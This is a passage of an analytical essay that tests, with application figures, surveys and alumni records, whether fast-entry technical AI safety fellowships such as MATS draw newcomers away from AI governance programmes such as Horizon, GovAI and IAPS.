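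Zurek counts roughly 15 to 20 governance programmes, so a lack of programmes doesn't explain the gap. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts fellowships by field and by how much preparation they require, and places about 13 policy programmes and 16 technical ones in the two most demanding levels. The author sorted them with an AI model's help and concedes that many placements are arguable. Most governance programmes are small. If 15 to 20 of them train about 500 people a year, the average is around 30 each. MATS alone would train 360 a year if it repeated its Summer 2026 intake three times, though some of those fellows work on governance.

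The technical total may also include lighter programmes. SPAR, which is remote, part-time and unpaid, has taken about 300 people in a single round. Someone who does a SPAR project in the evenings hasn't necessarily given up a governance career. Counting only full-time paid places would better show how many people technical research could be drawing away from governance.

In 2025 one field-builder counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, of which only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers, and reported that none of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Governance fellowships can also be research programmes, so the three are not a count of governance fellowships. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, classes the governance fellowships at GovAI and IAPS as primarily research programmes, along with MATS, ERA and Pivotal.

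The 2025 figure is now out of date even as a count of non-research programmes. GovAI's applied track took fellows in Summer 2026. GovAI recruits for it among people with experience in communications, advocacy, events and fundraising, as well as researchers who want to change direction. IAPS also offers an applied track, whose past fellows have run policy workshops and helped evaluate grant applications.

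### Too few places or too few good applicants

A low acceptance rate usually means that places are scarce, but it can also mean that most applicants aren't good enough. Suppose a governance fellowship has places for 3% of its applicants. If more than 3% are good enough, it will have to turn good applicants away. If fewer are, it will have to leave places empty or lower its standard.

MATS is the only programme with figures that show whether offers were limited by places or by a lack of qualified applicants. Its first screen set a very low bar, removing only applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and 90% of those who had ticked Policy and Strategy passed. Mentors ranked 6.7% of the people who had ticked Policy and Strategy, and 3.8% got offers. For Empirical, 8.7% were ranked and 6.4% got offers. In both cases more people met the mentors' standard than got an offer, so the number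 of places limited the number of offers.

Horizon also seems to have more good candidates than places, since it spends money on some of the applicants it rejects. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, it invites the best of those who just missed a place in its Career Accelerator to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington, gives them $400 in credit for having their applications reviewed, and adds them to lists of promising candidates. The post describes them as a small group but doesn't estimate how many there are.

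Zurek found unfilled places at a few governance fellowships, even though most such fellowships got plenty of applications. This is the main evidence against a shortage of places. It comes from Zurek's own study of fellowships, which the review describes as forthcoming. The study doesn't seem to have been published since, so nobody else can yet check which programmes these were or how many places stayed empty. Technical fellowships also leave places empty, though many accept under 3% of applicants.

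Places can stay empty for several reasons even when good applicants are available:

- Fellows need a mentor who wants them. At IAPS, mentors have the final say on whom they work with, so a good applicant interested in chip exports may not get a place if the only free mentor works on international institutions.
- The best applicants get several offers and decline most of them. yeedrag got offers from both ERA and Astra for the same winter and chose Astra. If ERA had no suitable replacement ready, that place could have stayed empty despite the 3,000 applicants.
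- Administrators make mistakes. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project, to the surprise of two mentors who had done the interviews. It turned out that there had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got in after all.
- Some programmes never commit to a fixed number. IAPS says that the size of its cohort will depend on the quality and composition of the applicant pool, so a cohort of 35 could reflect weak applicants, a good match with fewer mentors, or just caution.

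Programmes also can't be very sure who is good enough. In the analysis of MATS's selection, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. The coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with how well fellows did afterwards. These comparisons only include people MATS admitted, and because the weakest applicants are missing, any selection method looks worse than it is. Still, when a programme leaves places empty because nobody else met its standard, it has probably turned away some people who would have done well.

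An unfilled place at a governance fellowship would be better evidence of diversion if the programme could show that good candidates had declined its offers in favour of technical fellowships that started or replied sooner. Keeping a list of declined offers and the reasons for them would take little effort.

### Repeat applicants

The acceptance rate at one programme can be very different from a person's chance of getting into any programme. If five fellowships each get 1,000 applications for 40 places, each will publish a 4% acceptance rate, whether or not the same people applied to several. If 5,000 different people applied, 4% of them get a place, but if the same 1,000 people applied to all five, as many as 20% get one of the 200 places.

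The second case is closer to how people behave. yeedrag describes applications to seven programmes, nearly all for technical research, that took about 60 hours in total. Later applications take less time because many forms ask similar questions, and Astra accepted the references and coding score that an applicant had already submitted to MATS.

This probably exaggerates the competition for technical places more than for governance places. Technical applicants have more programmes to choose from, and at least two of those share parts of their application. A non-American governance applicant might have only a few suitable options. However, competition for some governance programmes could be exaggerated more, because technical applicants may also apply to IAPS or GovAI as a backup. Nobody outside those programmes knows how often they do.

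Repeat applications to the same programme inflate the totals further. *MATS fellow selection* finds that returning applicants do better than first-timers, mostly because more of them get through the early stages, so trying again is reasonable. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, and almost all invited people to reapply. Someone who reapplies can be counted three times in a year in MATS's totals but only once in the main Horizon Fellowship's. Adding up a year's applications would make technical research look three times as popular as governance work among people who were equally keen on both.

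That advice may also keep some people in the wrong field. The post describes rejected applicants who belong in governance but keep applying to technical fellowships, though it doesn't estimate how many there are. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses in both fields, sends such people a separate letter encouraging them to try the other field. Most organisations send everyone the same letter. If a technical programme tells someone who would have done good governance work to improve their coding and come back in four months, that person could keep applying for years. Whether the speed of entry influenced their first choice of field is a separate question.

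### Eligibility and the length of the form

Strict entry rules reduce the number of applicants per place, whatever the level of interest. The Cooperative AI fellowship had 17 applicants per place, partly because it accepts only PhD students. Tech Policy Press, which selects writers from around the world, had about 90. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship exclude most foreigners, so if either published a lower count than MATS's, the citizenship rules would explain most of the difference.

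IAPS has an office in Washington and can't provide US or UK work visas, but people in many countries can take part remotely, and applicants need no technical expertise. These rules would partly explain a very large number of applicants, so such a number would be weak evidence that many people with a realistic chance of a career in the US government want training.

The length of the application matters too, because it determines how many people with poor odds bother to apply. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a simple model for deciding. An applicant should compare the cost of the hours spent applying with the chance of success multiplied by what they would gain. In symbols, applying is worthwhile when

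p × (F + I − C) + V > H

where p is the chance of getting in, F is the stipend and other financial benefits, I is everything else the fellowship is worth to the applicant, C is the value of what they would otherwise do, V is the small value of what they learn from applying, and H is the cost of their time.

Pivotal's fictional undergraduate would gain £7,500 + £8,000 − £3,000 = £12,500 by getting in. Four hours on the application cost £80, and Pivotal sets V at £10, so applying is worthwhile if the chance of getting in is above 0.6%. The threshold would be 0.24% for a two-hour form and 3.4% for a 22-hour one. The inputs are guesses, especially I, but the calculation shows that a short form can attract many people who know they will probably be rejected.

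The amount of work required to be counted as an applicant varies between programs. In 2026, Pivotal cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor, because it had concluded that the time required was a significant burden on applicants. ERA's first form takes about two hours. The general application for MATS Summer 2026 took one to two hours, and applicants chose mentors only after passing the earlier stages. In the previous MATS round, yeedrag spent four hours on the general form and another 13 on applications to particular mentors before taking any tests. Some of the people counted in the Summer 2026 total might not have applied under the old system.

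Shorter forms attract some applicants more than others. Pivotal's other fictional applicant is an early-career professional with a £16,000 alternative, who would gain only £1,500 from a standard place and whose time is worth £60 an hour. With a three-hour form, applying makes sense for this person only if the chance of success is at least 11%, about 20 times the undergraduate's threshold. Stipends and short forms can therefore fill an applicant pool with students while people who already have good jobs stay away. This matters more for governance, where the main shortage is of people with direct experience of government. A governance fellowship could easily have 30 applicants for each place and hardly any with that experience.

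## The rise in applications to AI policy programmes since 2023

The little evidence available suggests that applications have risen faster for governance programmes than for technical ones. Horizon reports that applications across its programmes more than tripled in 2025, while applications to MATS rose by about a third over roughly the same period. If technical research were drawing a growing share of people away from governance, applications to governance programmes should have risen more slowly.

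That comparison covers one governance organisation and one mostly technical programme. GovAI, IAPS, TechCongress and Talos don't seem to have published applicant counts for successive years. Yearly counts from BlueDot Impact would be the most useful addition, because the same organisation recruits for introductory courses in both alignment and governance.

### Applications to MATS, 2022 to 2026

MATS has the longest series of application figures. Its own retrospectives cover 2023, with Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reporting on the summer round and the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* on the next. The later counts come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, has given acceptance rates for Summer 2022 and Summer 2025.

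| Round | Applications | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | About 7%, or 4.3% of first-stage applicants |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 5.7% of first-stage applicants |

On these figures, applications rose 4.8-fold in the three years to Summer 2026. The last increase probably overstates the growth, because MATS changed its application process. Kidd's two rates for Summer 2025 differ because many people started an application without finishing every stage. Seven per cent of the 1,454 completed applications is about 100 people. If 100 people are 4.3% of those who entered the first stage that summer, roughly 2,300 people entered it.

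In Summer 2026, applicants chose mentors only after passing the earlier stages, which means the 2,210 can only be first-stage applications. Compared with 2,300 a year earlier, that is no growth at all. (If some of the 2,300 never finished even the first form, there may have been a little.)

The earlier rounds are easier to compare if summer and winter rounds are treated separately, since each winter round drew fewer applications than the summer before it. Over two years, summer applications rose from 461 to 1,454 and winter applications from 429 to 1,296. Both roughly tripled, growing about 75% a year. Most of that growth came early, with summer applications rising 2.6-fold between 2023 and 2024 and then by only 23% the following year.

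The only figure from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is MATS's 33% acceptance rate for Summer 2022, its first round with open applications. The rate fell to 15% in Summer 2023. The number of applicants slightly more than doubled if both rounds had the same number of places, and rose by more if the 2022 round had fewer.

### Horizon's growth compared with MATS's

The Summer 2025 and Winter 2025–26 MATS rounds received 2,750 applications in total, 33% more than the 2,062 for the same two rounds a year earlier. Applications to Horizon, by contrast, "more than tripled", an increase of over 200%.

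Horizon's figure covers all its programmes together, so it would rise if Horizon ran more programmes in 2025 than in 2024, or if the same people applied to two of them. It is also a ratio without a total, so it doesn't show how many more applications Horizon received. If applications had risen from a hypothetical 300 to 1,000, Horizon would have gained 700, about as many as the 688 that MATS gained, even though Horizon's growth rate would be six or seven times as high.

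Applications to MATS also rose sharply a year earlier, so policy programmes may partly have been catching up. Still, it seems unlikely that research was attracting a rapidly growing share of newcomers in a year when applications to a major route into governance tripled.

What the tripling can't rule out is a steady loss. Let P be the number of people who would apply to governance programmes if research were no quicker to enter, and s the share of them that research diverts before they apply. Governance programmes then receive

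(1 − s) × P

applicants. If P triples and s stays the same, applications triple whether s is 1% or 50%. The number of people lost triples as well. With s at 10% and P rising from 1,000 to 3,000, governance applications go from 900 to 2,700, and the yearly loss goes from 100 people to 300.

Even a large change in s, the share of people diverted, would be hard to detect. If s doubled from 10% to 20% while P, the number of interested people, tripled from 1,000 to 3,000, applications would rise from 900 to 2,400, or 2.7-fold instead of threefold. Nobody knows P well enough to notice the difference. For diversion to cancel out a tripling of interest, s would have to rise from zero to two-thirds. Horizon's growth is therefore good evidence against a dramatic increase in diversion, but it is almost no evidence for or against a modest one.

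AI safety research can also draw people away from governance work after they apply to a policy programme. Someone who applies to both Horizon and MATS, and takes the MATS place because it starts sooner, still counts towards Horizon's tripled application total.

### Attention, layoffs and places

Public attention to AI probably explains a good part of the rise. But it should have raised interest in safety research as well as policy, and by 2025 growth at MATS had slowed. General enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain why Horizon's applications tripled that year. Something must have affected policy careers more than research careers, or Horizon more than MATS.

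One possible explanation is the cuts to the US federal workforce. Partnership for Public Service's *2025 in review* (2026) describes mass layoffs and the gutting of federal agencies that year. Many who lost their jobs would have had policy experience and a reason to stay in Washington, and Horizon wants people like that. The notice from the La Follette School invites experienced policy professionals who have recently become interested in AI to apply to the Career Accelerator. Few former officials could pass a machine-learning assessment, so the cuts would have raised Horizon's numbers but not MATS's, which fits the pattern.

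The cuts could also have reduced applications by making government careers look insecure to young people with other options. No published figures show how many of Horizon's applicants had recently left federal jobs, though Horizon could count them from their CVs. GovAI's London fellowship would be a useful comparison, because American layoffs should have had little effect on it. If its applications also tripled in 2025, the layoffs probably weren't the main cause.

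If the additional applicants were laid-off government officials, the rise would help AI governance, since candidates with direct experience of government are the scarcest. But it would have no bearing on whether safety research draws newcomers away, because someone who had spent 15 years at the Commerce Department was always unlikely to take up interpretability.

More places may have attracted more applicants too. MATS accepted 69 people for Summer 2023 and made 126 offers for Summer 2026, and it now runs three rounds a year instead of two. Applications grew much faster than places in each round, so the chance of getting in fell. Better odds are therefore unlikely to have drawn the extra applicants, though a bigger programme also has more alumni to tell others about it.

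Pivotal's places grew from 15 in 2024 to 38 in 2025. One field-builder guesses that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes have stayed about the same for roughly two years because capacity kept up with interest. If that holds for Pivotal, its applications grew about 2.5-fold in 2025, much closer to Horizon's growth than to MATS's. However, Pivotal takes people in both AI safety research and governance, so it is a poor control.

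Pay doesn't seem to have had much effect on the number of applications to MATS. Between Summer 2023 and the following winter, MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which let it take about 18 more people. Applications fell by 7%. In the next two years, they fell by 26% and 11% between summer and winter without a similar cut. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* mentions one person put off by the lower stipend.

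MATS advertised more broadly for Summer 2023, but *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* reports that this had not yet brought a massive influx. The large jump came a year later. Advertising might have taken that long to work, but the delay makes it a less convincing explanation.

### AI-written applications and repeat applicants

Language models have made application forms much quicker to fill in, which could raise application numbers without any rise in interest. MATS ran the written answers from its Summer 2026 applications through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer that Pangram rated as almost certainly AI-generated.

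The 37% of applicants flagged by Pangram give a rough upper limit on how much of the increase AI writing could explain. In a pool that has tripled, two out of every three applicants are extra, so a large part of the increase would remain unexplained even if none of the flagged applicants would have applied without AI. Many of them would have applied anyway and written the answers themselves. The limit isn't strict, because Pangram makes mistakes in both directions. It may flag people who write in a second language and use AI only to tidy their English, and it may miss people who edit the AI's text carefully.

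Applicants used AI more for the governance questions. Across the two alternative questions in each track, Pangram flagged about 51% of answers as AI-written for Technical Governance, 43% for Policy and Strategy and 35% for Empirical. One possible reason is that people who mainly wanted technical work ticked a governance track as an extra and used AI to answer its question. If so, the number of people who ticked governance tracks overstates interest in governance, but not by much. There were 26 Policy and Strategy answers for every 100 Empirical ones, and 22 after removing the flagged answers from both tracks.

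The analysis covers only one round, so it can't show whether AI writing has increased. Mentors ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their top choices looked AI-written, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation looked human-written. This suggests that applications flagged as AI-written added less to the supply of strong candidates than to the total number of applications.

Some of the growth also comes from people applying again. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the Summer 2026 applicants, or 26%, had applied to MATS before. The other 1,600 or so were first-time applicants, more than three times the whole Summer 2023 pool. Even allowing for the change in how MATS counts, most of the growth must have come from people who hadn't applied before.

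Mentors ranked new applicants less often than returning ones, who made up about a quarter of the pool but 46% of those ranked. Some returning applicants had presumably improved since their last rejection. The rise in total applications therefore overstates the rise in strong candidates, and the same may be true at Horizon.

MATS now partly fills in the application form for applicants from earlier 2026 rounds who sign in, so repeat applications could grow further. A jump in MATS applications for Winter 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of rising interest.

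Someone who applies to several programmes in the same season is counted once by each, but could be counted more than once in a combined total such as Horizon's. According to the La Follette School notice, people who mainly want a full-time placement should apply for the main fellowship instead of the Career Accelerator, which should limit the overlap. But someone unsure of their chances could reasonably apply for both.

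### How supply shapes the demand that programmes measure

The number of people who apply to AI policy programmes depends on what is open to them as well as on how many are interested. MATS seems to have had no governance mentors in Winter 2023–24, and the retrospective lists support for governance mentors among the changes planned for later rounds. People who wanted to study AI treaties that winter had no reason to apply, so they weren't counted. By Summer 2026 MATS had two governance tracks, and at least 445 people selected one of them. The increase in applicants therefore overstates the growth in interest in governance.

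The new tracks probably account for only a small part of MATS's overall growth. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 1,683 people who ticked Empirical in Summer 2026. If every other applicant had come only for governance, which is far from true, the Empirical applicants would still be 3.7 times as numerous as the whole Summer 2023 pool. (The change in counting inflates this figure too.)

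MATS picks its mentors first and then looks for applicants to suit them, so its choice of mentors strongly influences what its fellows do. In the retrospective, MATS acknowledged that backing too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the whole field. It was then training about 60 people and estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers. Interpretability featured in 52% of the fellows' presentations that winter, and MATS planned to make it less dominant.

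A shift in applicants towards technical research might only reflect which mentors a programme had the money to support. Someone equally happy to work on chip exports or interpretability could only choose interpretability at MATS in 2023. If governance lost that person, it was because MATS had no governance place for them, not because governance work was slower to enter.

### Who the new applicants are

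Even if applications to governance programmes rise sharply, governance could still lack the kind of people safety research recruits, most of whom have technical degrees. A thousand more applicants with degrees in international relations would be useful for many jobs, but few could design a way to verify how much computing power a country is using.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy programme grows from 300 applicants to 1,000 while the share with technical training falls from 30% to 12%. Total applicants more than triple, but technical applicants rise only from 90 to 120. That is growth of a third, no faster than MATS grew in 2025. Readers could not see this difference if the programme published only its total.

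No governance programme seems to publish its applicants' backgrounds by year, so outsiders can't tell whether research is drawing technical applicants away. Horizon is in the best position to find out. If its applications from computer scientists and engineers tripled as its total applications did, that would be evidence against a growing pull towards research.

A table in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that the share of MATS applicants whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% in Summer 2024 to 35% in Winter 2025–26, while the share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28%. This contradicts the commentary under the table, which describes applicants as becoming less credentialed. The Summer 2026 column can't resolve the contradiction because it adds up to only 75%. If the earlier columns are right, MATS was attracting more senior people, but the table doesn't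 separate doctorates in physics from those in political science, the distinction that matters here.

People also disagree about whether MATS's fellows have changed. One critic argues that the typical participant has got worse over the last few cohorts, and that by the end of the programme half of participants can't really say why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd thinks this is wrong, and says that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, have consistently gone up. The ratings in the unsigned analysis don't fit either account very well, because they averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2025–26.

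Mentors may be using different criteria from before, so stable ratings don't prove the critic wrong. The critic suspects that more mentors now look mainly for machine-learning skill. Kidd largely agrees, but thinks the change is good. He also says fellows showed little interest when MATS ran workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy.

Both sides therefore describe a programme whose fellows spend more time on experiments and less on the broader questions of governance research. Such fellows are less likely to have been candidates for governance work. If MATS's applicants have changed in the same way, the number of applicants to technical research could have tripled while a smaller share of them were drawn away from governance. But the dispute is about fellows, who may have changed even if applicants have not, because mentors who want machine-learning skill will pick people who have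 it from almost any pool.

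## What surveys and alumni records show about career choices

No published survey seems to have asked technical AI safety researchers whether they would have chosen governance if it had been as quick to enter. None seems to have asked for a second choice or listed entry time as a possible reason for a career decision. One small survey asked about feedback, and people in technical work complained about the lack of it more than people in governance did.

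The surveys closest to this question were done for other purposes. The largest is the 2024 EA Survey, which covers effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. 80,000 Hours (2025) uses it to measure its own influence, and has also surveyed its own users. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) describe a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by the company AE Studio. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* adds about 250 effective altruists. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* collects older results, and the unsigned analysis of selection at MATS includes a survey of MATS alumni.

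| Survey | Date | Respondents | Closest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey | 2024 | 2,078 effective altruists | Main strategy for having an impact through their career |
| 80,000 Hours user survey | 2022 | People who use its advice | What influenced their career plans |
| AE Studio | 2024 | About 375 people, nearly all from posts on two forums | How far they agree with statements about their field |
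| AGI Safety Fundamentals | – | 61 people, after an announcement on a forum | Next steps after the course |
| AI Safety Support | Early 2021 | People interested in AI safety, perhaps half from one video-maker's audience | Why they don't work on AI safety |
| Australia and New Zealand | – | 37 people working or hoping to work in AI safety | How much each of 15 barriers had held them back |
| MATS alumni survey | Q3 2025 | 123 alumni who chose to reply | What they credit MATS with |

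### What people say they plan to do

In the 2024 EA Survey, 18.5% of respondents gave research as their main strategy for having an impact, 15% chose earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate), and 14% were still deciding. Government and policy was a separate option, but "research" covered every cause from malaria to AI, and someone writing about chip exports at a think tank could reasonably have chosen it. These figures therefore can't show how people divide between technical research and governance work.

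80,000 Hours asked its users what had influenced their careers and summarised their answers by organisation and resource. Of the effective altruist resources, 61% named 80,000 Hours itself as the most influential. The summary doesn't show whether a reader who went into interpretability did so because a guide recommended the field or because it mentioned a fellowship that started in June. No later edition of this survey seems to be public.

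Course graduates are a better group to ask, because many of them are about to choose a career path. Most of the 61 people in the AGI Safety Fundamentals survey planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and many mentioned further reading or a degree. The published categories don't separate technical plans from governance plans. The only evidence for university AI safety groups is Zurek's impression that most organisers want to be researchers.

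AI Safety Support did ask people why they weren't working on AI safety, but that question is about staying out of the field altogether. One of its organisers, commenting under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, recalled that a substantial fraction of respondents wanted existing help they didn't know about. She couldn't remember the figure but guessed it was between 20% and 70%. If people don't know about existing help, some presumably don't know about governance programmes either, and a faster calendar wouldn't change that.

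MATS compared the research interests of 719 people who applied for Summer 2024 or Winter 2024–25 and gave their gender. They all applied to the same programme, so differences in programme timetables don't affect the comparison. Interest in AI governance was most skewed towards women, and interest in interpretability was most skewed towards men. MATS suggests that academic background explains the difference, since women are about 60% of people in the humanities and men about 80% of those in physics. This gives some support to the view that people choose work that fits their degrees, though speed of entry could still matter to people whose degrees would suit either field.

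### Patience and feedback

If technical research attracts people who can't bear to wait, they should be unusually impatient. AE Studio measured something close to this with a standard set of questions about whether people would rather have a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later. Both alignment researchers and effective altruists turned out to be very patient. Among alignment researchers, the less patient ones were slightly keener on theoretical work, which is slow to produce usable results. (The correlation was 0.19, so patience accounts for about 4% of the variation, and AE Studio tested a great many relationships.)

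This is weak evidence against the idea that impatience, as a personality trait, pushes people into technical research. It isn't evidence against an effect of the wait itself, because even a very patient person with two months of savings can't take a job that starts in eight months. AE Studio also had no governance group for comparison. Its second sample was limited to effective altruists actively working on causes other than technical alignment, from global health to animal welfare.

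Most of the alignment researchers didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) within five years. A delay matters most to people who expect advanced AI soon, so in early 2024 it probably mattered a lot to only a minority of researchers. They may well expect advanced AI sooner now.

More than 60% of them supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Governments would probably have to enforce a pause, so many people were doing technical work while wanting something that governance work is more likely to achieve. They may have been diverted from governance work, or they may have chosen technical work because they knew a lot of mathematics and thought they would be very bad at policy work.

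Respondents to AE Studio's survey were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations. AE Studio suspects this is because people can make measurable and prestigious progress on them in the short term. If researchers choose between technical topics on that basis, they could plausibly choose between technical research and governance the same way. But the survey had no question about this, and AE Studio has a reason to favour its explanation, since it promotes approaches it thinks others neglect.

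The survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand has the most direct evidence on feedback. Respondents rated how much a lack of good feedback on their AI safety work had hindered them, from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The 21 people in technical work, or aiming for it, averaged 2.50, while the 13 in governance averaged 1.23. The technical group also rated a lack of mentors as a greater hindrance, averaging 3.30 compared with 2.62 for the governance group.

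At face value, this is the opposite of what the feedback argument implies. But the groups are small, and feedback had the largest gap of the 15 barriers, so chance probably exaggerated the difference. The governance group may also have produced less work to comment on. Anyone who had already left governance because of poor feedback would be in the technical group or in neither. The survey still makes it harder to claim that newcomers to governance feel they get too little feedback while newcomers to technical research don't.

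Governance respondents felt more held back by money (2.92 versus 1.90) and by a lack of well-paid local jobs (3.46 versus 2.81). The question about money included unpaid time off for training as an example. Paying people while they wait or train might therefore help this group more than shortening the wait, at least outside the United States.

AE Studio also found that effective altruists overestimated how much their community values research and coding skills, and underestimated how much it values communicating ideas. A newcomer with the same mistaken impression might choose technical research because it seems to be what everyone respects, which supports the argument about visibility and status more than the one about speed. The effective altruist half of the survey calls for some caution, because a commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* who had much larger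 samples disputed its finding that effective altruists care less about AI risk than about animal welfare, and pointed out that the answer depends heavily on how engaged the respondents are.

### Where alumni go

What people did after a programme is better evidence than their explanations of why they did it. But the programmes mostly report whether alumni stayed in AI safety, and they count both technical research and governance work as staying.

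| Programme | Alumni | What the source reports | Share in governance work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 446 | About 80% work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field | – |
| Horizon Fellowship | "Dozens" | Over 90% moved into full-time roles | – |
| Pivotal | 129 | Destinations include the UK's AI Security Institute, GovAI, IAPS and DeepMind | – |
| IAPS | – | Government, industry, and think tanks such as RAND and the Institute for Progress | – |
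| Nine fellowships, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | 647 | About 80% work in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits | – |

GovAI doesn't seem to have published a breakdown of its alumni either. Horizon's 90% figure is the closest to a retention rate for policy, since Horizon presents it as evidence that fellows go on contributing to technology policy. But the figure is advertising, and it might include someone who moved from a Senate office to a company's public affairs team.

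Chris Clay compiled the data on nine fellowships from LinkedIn, using AI tools to extract the information and then judging by eye who worked in AI safety. He describes the 80% figure as directional. Zurek thinks the true figure for all such fellowships is unlikely to be much higher and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. Clay also estimated that about 4.5% of alumni, or roughly 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

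If the 80% figure is roughly right, about one in five alumni has left the field. Any who would have made good policy analysts are lost to governance entirely, which is worse than if they had stayed in technical research and could still advise regulators.

The MATS alumni survey recorded whether people worked for government, so MATS should be able to fill in at least part of the missing column. The survey's other employment figures need checking first. Of the 11 respondents whose latest cohort was 6.0, 100% are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 91% at a frontier lab, which is possible only if nearly all of them were counted in both categories.

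The same alumni most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill (32 people) and strengthening their CV (30), followed by professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). People noticed these benefits afterwards, so they may not be what attracted them to the program. Someone might still choose MATS over a governance fellowship that started sooner but did little for their CV.

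### Moves between the two fields

Clay's post also counts the people who did one fellowship and then another. The ten commonest pairs of programmes account for 77 links between them, in either direction:

- 50 links join two technical programmes or two governance programmes, such as MATS and SPAR (13) or GovAI and IAPS (9).
- 23 involve ERA or Pivotal, which take people in both fields.
- Four join MATS and Talos, the European policy fellowship.

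MATS and GovAI, the two largest programmes in the data, aren't among the ten pairs with the most links. The tenth pair has four links, so at most four people can have moved between MATS and GovAI. Even the four links between MATS and Talos may not be changes of field, since MATS has had its own governance fellows.

Clay also found that only 15 of the 218 MATS alumni did any later fellowship, so at most 7% went from MATS into a governance fellowship. Of GovAI's 118 alumni, 12 did a later fellowship, so at most about 10% moved in the other direction through fellowships. The real numbers are probably much lower. But these counts leave out anyone who goes straight from MATS to a job, such as one on a Senate committee, and experienced researchers have little reason to do a second fellowship.

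The counts also aren't entirely consistent. Only four of the 12 IAPS alumni had done another fellowship, yet there are nine links between IAPS and GovAI. Clay adds that people are less likely to list less competitive programmes on LinkedIn, which would hide some early changes of direction.

Records identify a few people who moved between technical and governance work. Severin Field went from MATS to IAPS, and ERA's *Our Fellows* describes Christopher Leong, who took the technical course ARENA and later became a technical governance fellow. Longterm Wiki notes that MATS alumni have gone into policy and that a founder of the Center for AI Policy came from MATS. Sumaya Nur Adan may have moved from governance to technical work. She wrote about the international network of AI safety institutes at IAPS, co-founded an AI security organisation, and then began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford,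 though her doctorate could easily be about governance.

Three moves into governance and one doubtful move out of it don't show which direction is more common, especially since IAPS naturally features people who ended up there. The cases do show that at least some technical people can still move into governance. IAPS now recruits for its applied track among researchers who want to become practitioners, and two of the four mentors it features from 2026 have master's degrees in computer science or data science.

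Jobs at companies further complicate the count. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes a governance fellow named Claire, who pursued work with the UN and the US government, became a research scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. She has stayed in the subject, but it is less clear whether a company job like hers counts as governance work.

### What a move would mean

If technical research initially diverted someone who later moves to governance, it delayed their governance work. MATS reports that about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, so someone could easily spend 15 months there before moving. For a person who expects their work to matter for ten years, that is an eighth of that time. The technical training would make up for the delay if it made them about 14% more useful per year in governance, which seems quite achievable for someone who goes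 on to design ways of verifying an AI treaty. If they expect their work to matter for only three years, the training would have to make them 71% more useful per year.

The person may also have become interested in policy only after working on AI systems and starting to worry about who controlled them. In that case, technical research led them to governance, and a faster route into governance would have made no difference. Employers could distinguish these cases by asking new staff when they first seriously considered a governance job.

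The number of people who move says little by itself about how many were diverted. Let d be the share of technical fellows who were diverted, a the share of diverted people who later move to governance, and b the share of everyone else who does. The share of all fellows who move is then

M = d × a + (1 − d) × b

which gives d = (M − b) / (a − b). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of fellows move and that 2% of those who were never diverted do. If half of all diverted people eventually find their way back, 6% of fellows were diverted. If only a tenth do, the figure is nearly 38%. Alumni records can supply M, but nobody has measured a or b. The more permanent diversion is, the fewer moves it produces, so the most harmful kind is also the hardest to see in the records.

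Timing also hides some career moves. The MATS survey went out in the third quarter of 2025, and 33 of the 106 respondents in its breakdown by cohort belonged to cohort 8, which began that summer. These people had only just left the programme or were still in it.

### Who is missing from the records

All of these sources reach people through the AI safety and effective altruism communities, but much of the governance workforce comes from elsewhere. Yvette Bourcicot, for example, joined IAPS after more than two decades in national security and technology policy, most recently as a senior US Army official. People like her are unlikely to have seen a survey posted on the EA Forum, so the surveys will make the governance workforce look smaller and younger than it is. They are less misleading about whether quick technical fellowships divert people from governance, because the people who might be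 diverted are mostly in those communities already.

Alumni surveys miss people who don't respond. The 123 people who answered the MATS survey are a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows that MATS now counts, and the analysis of MATS selection warns that they skew towards the engaged and successful. Someone who left technical research for a policy job may feel less attached to MATS and not respond. Suppose 12 of the 123 worked in governance. The share for all fellows would be 6% if the other fellows did so at half that rate, and 24% if they did so at three times that rate.

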